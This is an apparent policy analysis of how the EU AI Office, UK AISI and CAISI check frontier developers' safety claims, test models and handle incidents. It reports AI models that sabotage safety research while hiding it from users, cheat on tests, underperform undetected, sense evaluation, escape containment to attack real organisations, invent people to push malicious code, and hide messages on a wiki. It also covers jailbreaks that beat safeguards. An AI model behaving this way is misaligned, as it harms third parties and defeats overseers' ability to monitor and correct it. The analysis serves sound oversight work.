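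An office also has to consider who made the model it uses. Using OpenAI's model to screen OpenAI's incident reports would create a conflict of interest, and sending Anthropic's reports to that model through an ordinary commercial service would put a competitor's secrets on OpenAI's computers. Running a model on the government's own machines avoids the leak, but the office may have to use a less capable one.

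For now, the safest way to use a model is as one of two screeners. A person and a model each screen every report, and a third reader settles their disagreements. People and models probably miss different things, so their mistakes should be less correlated than those of two colleagues who trained together. This arrangement saves less on salaries than replacing the person would. In the two-week case, there are only a few pages, so a person should read them all anyway.

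### Whether regulators receive too much or too little

AI regulators may not receive enough documents to need any of this. Cal OES gave California's legislators no number when they asked about reports in August. If ten large developers each sent the state four summaries and two incident reports a year, the total would be 60 documents. To reach 2,000, each company would have to send about four a week.

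The objection is right about the number of reports. Fines in California are low, the law defines incidents narrowly, and state officials are much more likely to miss something because nobody reported it than because they received too many reports. For now, over-reporting is a risk for regulators in places where fines are large and reporting duties are broad. The single incident report that OpenAI filed in the EU, perhaps without being required to, is not a burden on its own but may be an early case of defensive reporting.

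The length of reports is already a problem, however. A single risk report can occupy a small team for days, and developers lose nothing by adding another annex. The number of reports could also grow, because AI agents that work around the clock can produce near misses faster than people can describe them. If a law required developers to report every attempt by an agent to get around a restriction, and let them file automatically, the number of reports could easily rise from 2,000 a year to 2,000 a week.

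An office that receives few disclosures should set its thresholds low and ask for near misses while it has time to read them. At two days each, 60 documents would take one reviewer 120 working days. If the reviewer records which ones proved serious and which details showed that they were, the office will have its own known cases for testing screeners when the volume grows.

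## Checking whether a developer's claims are true

The reviewer who has read the two-week warning has to check the company's claims that its model has crossed a threshold for hacking ability and that the planned safeguards are sufficient. Testing can settle the claim about hacking fairly quickly. If the reviewer's colleagues get the model to break into a well-defended practice network, it has the ability, whatever the company's own scores were. The claim about safeguards is harder to settle, because testers' failure to get past them doesn't show that others would fail too.

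### Which claims a government can check

| Claim | How to check it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The model can carry out a certain attack | Run the test | Whether the attack would work outside the test |
| The model cannot carry out the attack | Try hard to make it succeed | Whether better testers would have succeeded |
| The safeguards stop misuse | Attack them | Whether a different attack would work |
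| Training took a certain amount of computing power | Inspect chip records and electricity bills | What the chips were working on |
| Only certain staff use an unreleased model | Inspect access logs and interview staff | Use that left no record |
| The company will delay a release if a new risk appears | Hardly possible in advance | Almost everything |

Tests can refute a reassuring claim much more easily than they can confirm one. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot complete a certain attack, and the model fails in all ten of the testers' trials. The model's true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/10)), and a criminal can try more than ten times. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

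Inspectors need records to check some claims, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Some laws use that figure to decide which models they cover, but nobody can measure it by querying the finished model. An inspector would multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 90 days perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, they also use about 60 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A company that reported only a third of that computing power would have to explain its electricity bill, which is better evidence than the company's own logs because it comes from a supplier. If the company said the chips had spent two of the three months serving customers, the inspector would have to check the logs and talk to the engineers.

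A company's internal use of a model is even harder to check, because the company keeps nearly all the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can complete alone, had a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), METR caught the model cheating so often that METR did not trust its own measurement. It instead used other test results and incident reports from OpenAI to judge that the model would not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but some of that evidence came from the company whose model METR was judging.

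A system card is a developer's published technical report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Before testing a model, officials can check how much of its card an outsider could verify. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* did this by comparing that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The work requires no access to a model, so even a small office could do it.

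### How a pre-deployment test works

The developer and the government testers first agree on which version the testers get, for how long, with which safeguards switched off, and who may publish the results. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers internal security information and models at several stages of development (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). In the two-week case, the office should ask for the exact version the company plans to release, and for a copy without safeguards.

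Testers then choose their tests, ideally before they see any results, so that they can't drop the ones they dislike. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, looked roughly level with leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but in CAISI's evaluation it trailed them on a set of tests CAISI had committed to in advance. Testers could still pick a set that favours one side, and CAISI's mandate includes promoting American interests. In this case, a second government's findings support CAISI's conclusion. UK AISI found that V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

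Engineers next connect the model to tools, write its instructions and limit the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) it can use. If the limit is too low, the test can miss something the model is able to do. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, it allowed 100 million tokens and found that the model's performance was still improving at that limit. UK AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes use it, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. CAISI used it to test DeepSeek V4 Pro. Shared software makes it easier for one government to repeat another's test.

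Testers compare their results with the developer's. A mismatch does not prove that the developer lied, because the two sides may have used different versions of the model, tools, budgets or numbers of attempts. Testers can also miss useful information if they check only whether the results agree. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish by itself. UK AISI's results were consistent with this but indicated that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

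Finally, after the testers report their findings, the developer needs time to reproduce each flaw, fix it and let them try again. If the testers have only two weeks, they should report each flaw on the day they find it, because a polished report on day 14 would come too late to change anything.

### What each level of access allows testers to conclude

| Access | What testers can conclude | What they still cannot tell |
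|---|---|---|
| API with safeguards on | What an ordinary user could get from the model | Whether a low score reflects inability or refusal |
| API with safeguards off | At least how capable the model is | Whether the safeguards work |
| A view of the safeguards' internal decisions | Where the safeguards are weak | How long an outsider would need to find the same flaw |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it openly planned to cheat or noted that it was in a test | What it worked out without writing it down |
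| The model's weights | What an attacker could do after stealing and retraining it | How the company uses the model |

The rows of the table are not cumulative. Testers who have only the unprotected model learn nothing about the protected one, so an office needs access to both.

UK AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that a model's written reasoning can reveal sabotage it doesn't mention to the user. The testers placed the model in the middle of tasks where an AI had already begun to sabotage safety research, to see whether it would continue. It actively did so about 1 per cent of the time. In 76 per cent of those cases, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but not in what it told the user. UK AISI did not have earlier models' full reasoning, which made comparisons with them unreliable.

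Developers do not always give testers the access they need. When UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80 per cent of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing, according to OpenAI.

Testers with access to a model's internal workings can look for thoughts that the model never writes down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes measuring internal signs that a model suspected it was being tested, even when it did not say so. A government tester with only an API would have to take those measurements on trust. But anyone can download the weights of Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, so governments can get the deepest access to some of the models whose makers they know least well.

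### What UK AISI found

UK AISI's best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and Doing Life uses a network with more security than the one in The Last Ones. The table gives results from 2026.

| Model | The Last Ones | Other simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Did not complete Cooling Tower |
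| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Did not complete Cooling Tower |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Did not complete Doing Life, but reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 |

The figures for the first Mythos version come from The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, and the figures for the newer version come from Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The GPT-5.5 results come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the GPT-5.6 Sol results come from OpenAI's system card.

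Ten attempts is a small sample. If GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. For the two versions of Mythos Preview, the figure is 37 per cent. Better evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview had improved is that it completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. The simulated networks also have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real company with a good security team would be a harder target.

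UK AISI's tests of safeguards were less favourable to OpenAI. The company had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with many different forbidden requests. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours, so OpenAI's result was accurate for one jailbreak but was little evidence that the safeguards would stop others. OpenAI worked to fix each one UK AISI found, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar flaws.

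The testers had help that no criminal would get. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the reasoning of the AI monitor that enforced them, and they saw immediately which messages the filters had flagged. An outsider without this help would probably need much longer.

Safeguards can still be useful despite these results. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested. But for some kinds of malicious request, its experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one of two models released six months apart as they did to break the other. Anthropic judges the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 to be extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. UK AISI was among those who attacked them, but the conclusion is Anthropic's own.

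In July 2026 UK AISI learned of behaviour by Mythos 5 that it had not set out to test. It had run hacking exercises 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in ten runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

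Nine of the ten runs came from Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so these figures don't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves in a fifth of such tasks. The testers also erred by giving some instructions that wrongly led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules, and by not monitoring the runs live. UK AISI now plans to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run and check that every task has a legitimate solution.

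Ticong reports that Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and in the model's behaviour, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its monitoring. Anthropic later said that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. UK AISI would have been well placed to check this claim before release, but Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 in time, although comparable American organisations did get access. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

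In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It dropped the request after 17 days. When asked whether the restored access would last, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

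### Why CAISI is missing from the system cards

Transformer observed that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Part of this is easy to check. The contents page of Anthropic's card lists four sections on UK AISI's work, covering hacking ability, attacks on safeguards, the model's behaviour, and how well people can monitor the model, but none on CAISI. OpenAI's card covers UK AISI's work on the same four subjects.

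This shows that UK AISI does detailed work for both companies and that both are willing to credit it. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that every major American developer has agreed to CAISI's tests, so lack of permission does not explain CAISI's absence.

The absence does not show that CAISI found nothing. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company had to take it offline on 12 June. Anthropic had published its card on 9 June, so CAISI may have finished too late. The two institutes may also have been looking for different things. A finding that a model can help design a weapon is important, but it is not a vulnerability in a safeguard, and a government may not want a company to publish it.

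Politics is another possible explanation. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The restriction was either partial or brief, because CAISI (2026) published an assessment of GLM-5.2 containing figures from mid-July. The assessment found the Chinese model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released six months before it. The government may be more willing to publish the scores of a rival country's models than the weaknesses of its own companies' models. CAISI used to be more open about American models, and NIST's website still lists pre-deployment tests that CAISI ran jointly with its British counterpart.

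CAISI has also helped find flaws, as Anthropic acknowledged in its account of working with both institutes. I suspect that CAISI finds fewer flaws than UK AISI because it has far fewer staff, but the system cards are weak evidence of how big the gap is. CAISI could settle this without revealing any secrets by publishing how many models it tested, how many flaws it reported and how many the developers fixed.

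### How tests can mislead

When testing time is short, the most complicated tests are the first to suffer. UK AISI had limited time with GPT-6 Astra and could not complete the tests in which the model works through long tasks as an agent. It found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but could not establish whether the model would succeed. A reader who knew only that UK AISI had tested Astra before release might assume the testing was more complete than it was.

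Weak prompting can also make test scores understate what a determined attacker could do with a model, because the attacker may spend months finding better instructions and tools. Cheating can inflate scores. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12 per cent of UK AISI's agent hacking tests, so testers have to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

The version an office tests may also differ from the one customers get. Mythos Preview's scores rose within about a month of its launch, and in August OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna under the same names as the July versions. An office should record the exact version it tested and ask the developer to report every later change to the model or its safeguards. Otherwise an official could reassure a minister about a model that the company has already replaced.

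Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model that mentions tests less often may still suspect them just as often. Some models can also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to do this in adversarial tests, the model could avoid detection. Those tests didn't show that it underperforms unprompted, but they make a low score less reassuring. More realistic tests, deeper access and comparisons with the model's behaviour in ordinary use all help.

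### In-house testers or licensed auditors

A government could leave much of this work to private auditors and check the auditors instead. The draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for testing firms and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms. They acknowledge that this would take the institute beyond its current remit and warn against overstretching its technical staff.

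Cost is not the main obstacle. An in-house review costs about $210,000 in staff time, using the earlier assumptions that a full review takes 120 person-days and each post costs $350,000 a year. Even if an auditor charged twice as much, each review would cost a large developer less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue. The government would save money if developers paid.

A government would also have to consider the auditors' incentives, since a firm that relies on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Long relationships do have benefits, because testers who know a company's systems waste less time. OpenAI gave four private testing groups access to GPT-5.6 for over a month, longer than the entire two-week case. A government could keep some of these benefits by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

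The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that research centres the federal government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check developers' claims. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. Agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal addresses a weakness in Trump's June order, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. An outside assessor would slow the process down but could catch the agency's mistakes. But the centres depend on government contracts, so they may find it easier to contradict a developer than to contradict the agency that funds them.

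Outside testers can have accidents too. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests with the security firm Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. UK AISI's experience the same month suggests that in-house testing does not guarantee safety, so a licence should cover containment as well as expertise.

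Even with good auditors, a government needs its own people to write the standards, run classified tests and repeat some of the auditors' reviews. Suppose auditors carry out 30 reviews a year and do six of them badly. If officials repeat five at random, and a repeat always exposes bad work, they have about a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one of the six. The repeats would take 600 person-days a year, which is the work of three full-time reviewers, compared with 18 to do all 30 reviews in-house. But those three would have to be at least as good as the auditors and have the same access to the models.

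## How the EU AI Office reviews documentation on systemic-risk models

Unlike UK AISI, which usually starts with a model, the EU AI Office usually starts with documents, because the AI Act and the Code of Practice require companies with systemic-risk models to describe in writing how they assess and limit those risks. All the enforcement steps the office has made public since August 2026 have been requests for more information.

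### What arrives, and when

The office can open a file on a model before the company finishes training it. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The 90-day, 20,000-chip training run described earlier would pass 10²⁵ operations on day 15, so the office could know about such a model months before its release.

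| Document | What it contains | When the office gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Evidence that the model has reached the threshold | Within two weeks |
| Safety and Security Framework | The company's risk thresholds, tests, safeguards and division of responsibility | Within five business days of the company adopting or changing it |
| Model Report | One model's abilities, test results and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it | By the release date |
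| Technical documentation | The model's design, training method, data and energy use | When the office asks |
| Serious-incident report | What happened, the harm, the likely cause and the response | Two to 15 days after the company learns its model was involved |

The Act requires the notification, the technical documentation and the incident reports. The Code, which binds only its signatories, adds the framework, the Model Report and the exact deadlines for incident reports. A company that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has promised to trust signatories more and to send other companies more requests, according to Christoph, who names Meta as the most prominent company outside the Code.

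The framework covers the whole company and changes rarely, so a reviewer can study it before any particular model is ready. It also has to divide responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. If a Model Report calls a risk acceptable, the reviewer can look up who owned that risk and who had to check the owner's judgement.

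In the two-week case, a reviewer in Brussels would already have the company's framework, so she could look up what "crossed the threshold" means and which safeguards the company promised to apply at that point. But she might not get the Model Report until the day of the release. If a company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, the Code lets it deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. For the most capable models, companies must update the report at least every six months.

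The deadline for an incident report depends on the harm. Companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must then file further reports every four weeks until they have resolved the incident. The Commission has published a template for these reports and states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The facts in a report could still lead the office to open a case.

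### The first requests for information

On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce risks, report incidents and secure their models.

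Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described its questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Separately, the Commission asked an undisclosed number of developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety and security. It asked how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' security advice.

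It makes sense to ask about these subjects in writing, because a tester with access to a model cannot observe most of them. A company's answers also give inspectors specific claims to check later. If a developer writes that 40 employees can access a model's weights, inspectors can check that number against an access log.

Only some providers received requests in the first round. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

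Not sending formal requests to companies that already talk to the office saves both sides time and rewards cooperation. But a company risks a fine for giving a misleading answer to a formal request, and not for giving one in an informal conversation. If the office intends to rely on something it learned informally, it should ask the company to confirm it in reply to a formal request.

According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a simple request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one. This is reasonable for a company that has misunderstood the question, but it also gives an uncooperative company extra time.

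The office has also opened three channels for information from people other than the provider. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes who can use each one. Any person or organisation can complain about a suspected breach that falls under the office's exclusive authority. Companies that build products on someone else's model can report that its provider has fallen short on documentation, copyright or security. People who work with a provider can blow the whistle through a secure and confidential tool.

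The companies that build products with the model may be especially useful. They receive some of the provider's documentation and use the model every day, so they can notice when it doesn't behave as documented. A whistleblower can reveal that a test in the Model Report was the best of several, which even a careful reader of the report would not discover.

### Incidents that companies did not report

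OpenAI's record of reporting incidents to the AI Office in 2026 is uneven. It reported the July break-in at Hugging Face, but Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who co-led its work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

OpenAI filed no formal report about an earlier incident at RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed no report had arrived, and infers that OpenAI may read the duty to report rather narrowly.

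Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third incident, in which its agents had used a German-language wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission told Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported it. The Commission does not publish these reports, so an outsider cannot easily tell which account is right.

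The Act also requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about the wiki weeks before the company publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, declined to say when the report on the wiki arrived. He warned companies that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and must describe precisely what the companies plan to do.

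### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped the companies' control. The requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents that summer in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

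The Commission asked for more information in November. Its main questions, given in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, required the companies to list all instances in which their models had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

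Asking for every breach is a good way to avoid relying on the vague definition of a serious incident. OpenAI can argue that the RubyGems episode was too minor to report on its own initiative, but that argument would not justify leaving it off a list of all breaches. The list can still be incomplete if the company never noticed a breach. Outsiders revealed the RubyGems episode about four months after it happened, so the office should compare the companies' lists with what researchers, employees and hacked organisations have found.

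Some of the questions came from the Scientific Panel, the independent experts whom the European Commission appointed in June. Most work at universities, and the Commission allows no more than three nationals of any one country. Members serve renewable two-year terms and have signed confidentiality declarations. The panel held a special meeting about the escaped models on 9 October and met again on 23 November to plan its work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

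Outside experts can help an office that is unsure what to ask. They may be even more useful for judging the answers, because a vague reply about "improved isolation" can look adequate to anyone who has never built a test environment. The Commission mentions the panel's questions but does not say whether panel members will read the replies. Mätzler reports that the office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and that person could at least read the replies from inside the office.

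### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was testing its models when they escaped in the Hugging Face case. Some lawyers therefore think the incident falls outside the Act, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen, however, considers the existing rules perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents (The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026)).

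The simplest argument that the Act applies is that one of the models may already have been on the market. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the models as pre-release versions. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the two was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU when the test ran, the exemption would not cover Sol, though it might still cover the other model.

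A second argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then attacked a real company's servers. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory to gather data. OpenAI had meant to keep its models in a sealed environment, so a court might hesitate to treat the accident as real-world testing.

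The third argument is that a provider's duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports this view in connection with Anthropic's Mythos. On this view, the office has a legal basis for some oversight of a model that a company plans to sell in the EU, because the Act addresses dangerous hacking abilities from pre-training onwards. The Commission's guidelines for providers also count a model's life from the start of its main training run. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that an explicit exemption for testing must have some effect, and that this reading leaves it very little.

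Even if the Act applies, the break-in has to count as a serious incident, which the Act defines as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Stealing the answers to a test does not clearly fit any of these, though damage to Hugging Face's systems might count as harm to property. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, is clearer because it lists cyberattacks as reportable events.

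Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that OpenAI had to report this break-in, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. Hennis doubts that OpenAI was required to file a report it sent the EU in 2026. Lawyers who have studied the Act evidently disagree about the most public AI incident of the year, so it is hard for a company's safety team to decide within five days whether an incident must be reported.

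The office has a stronger case for asking questions than it would have for imposing a fine. OpenAI sells other models in the EU and must give the office an account of how it manages their risks. How it contains its models during tests is relevant to that account, whatever the status of the model that escaped. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the office had asked in its first requests whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, so the office already treats containment as part of security.

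To fine OpenAI for failing to contain a model under test, the Commission would have to persuade the Court of Justice that the exemption does not apply. The break-in also happened in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission may prefer to keep asking questions, because a defeat in court would confirm that the Act has a gap at the point where models are most capable and least tested. EU legislators could close the gap by requiring providers to report any unauthorised access to outside systems, including during tests.

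### How many people read the files

Published figures for the office's staff range from 36 to more than 140 because some cover the whole office and others only one unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the whole office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's figure of 36, from late July, covers the unit that evaluates models. That is probably the AI safety unit, and the figure may exclude vacancies or temporary staff.

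About 40 staff is the right number to use in judging how well the office can review systemic-risk models. Many of the other 100 work on different parts of the Act or on promoting AI in Europe. They include lawyers whom the reviewers will need, but few could assess a test of a model's hacking ability. Appointing a lead scientific adviser strengthens the office's expertise but adds only one person. The Scientific Panel's members advise part-time and are not employees.

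Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph cites the figure without giving the calculation behind it, but explains that the staff and budget the Commission has planned look inadequate for the work ahead. All 160 would supervise general-purpose models, so the fairer comparison is with the 40 people now in the office's safety unit, not with its total staff of 140. To reach the target in four years, the unit would have to grow by about 41 per cent a year.

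A rough calculation suggests what such an increase would achieve. Suppose 12 companies provide systemic-risk models, and each year every company releases four models and sends two updated Model Reports, one revised framework and two incident reports. A reviewer is assumed to need 15 working days for a new Model Report, five for an update, ten for a framework, and ten for an incident report and its follow-ups. The reviews would then take 100 days a year for each company, or 1,200 in total. Requests for information to 30 companies, at ten days each, would take another 300 days.

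If 60 per cent of the unit's 40 people review files, while the rest build tests, write guidance and manage, the office has 24 reviewers. Each would spend about 63 of 200 working days a year on documents. Testing a model takes 120 person-days, as in the earlier estimate for CAISI. The table shows how many models the reviewers could test in their remaining time.

| Size of unit | Releases by each company | New models a year | Days each reviewer spends on documents | Models the unit could also test |
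|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Four a year | 48 | 63 | 27 |
| 40 | One a month | 144 | 123 | 15 |
| 160 | One a month | 144 | 31 | 135 |

On these numbers, the office can read everything it receives even if companies release a model every month, but it cannot also test most of those models. With 40 people it would test about one in ten, and with 160 nearly all of them. Pour Demain's target therefore looks reasonable if the EU wants to check the companies' claims for itself, but excessive if it only wants to read them.

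The estimate of 15 days for a Model Report is the least certain. A good report on a slightly improved model might take three days to review, and a poor one on a new kind of model might take 40. The work also arrives in bursts. If all 30 companies answered their requests in the same fortnight, the answers would occupy all 24 reviewers for more than 12 working days, and a Model Report that arrived in that fortnight would have to wait.

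The office can call on ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, for some help. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. But the office's workload may also grow. Christoph notes that the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the Act would make the office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A popular chatbot could then draw far more complaints than the model behind it.

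### Companies' own definitions and claims

Some problems with the documents would remain even if the office had more staff. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office enforces the Act using definitions that companies largely write themselves. The Code requires a company to justify some of its choices, such as the level of risk it accepts, but gives it considerable freedom to decide what counts as an adequate justification. Each company also decides when it has tested enough.

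One of her examples comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI assumed it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. This choice is cautious because it is more likely to overstate the danger than understate it, but it makes the score hard to compare with another company's.

Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks, completes 40, fails 35 and refuses 25. Counting refusals as successes gives a score of 65 per cent, counting them as failures gives 40 per cent, and leaving them out gives 53 per cent. Three companies with identical models could each send the office an honest Model Report with a different score, and a reviewer who compared only the scores would rank one model as much more dangerous than another. The reviewer can avoid this by asking every company how many tasks its model refused.

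Other choices have no technical answer. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, explaining that its main safeguard was the model's good behaviour. A reviewer can check how much harder monitoring has become, but measurement can't settle how much loss of monitoring is acceptable, and the company currently decides that. The office asked about monitoring in November, which suggests that someone there had noticed the issue.

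Martino Lena proposes that the office publish a list of the points in a model's life when a company has to make such a judgement. Each company would record its choice and reasons at every point. The office could then see which companies regularly differed from the others, without having to decide in advance which choice was right. The list would make Model Reports longer, and companies would soon learn which reasons reviewers accept. Even so, it would take less work than writing a detailed safety standard that might be out of date within a year.

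Critics also worry that the office takes too many claims on trust. The think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argued this in an open letter to EU leaders in November, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. Uuk summarises the letter as saying that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

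Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. Placing two officials at each of five companies would require ten people, a quarter of the present safety unit. They would learn about incidents sooner than colleagues in Brussels and could see tests that never appear in a Model Report. The office would probably have to rotate them regularly, because people who spend years inside a company tend to adopt its view of what is normal.

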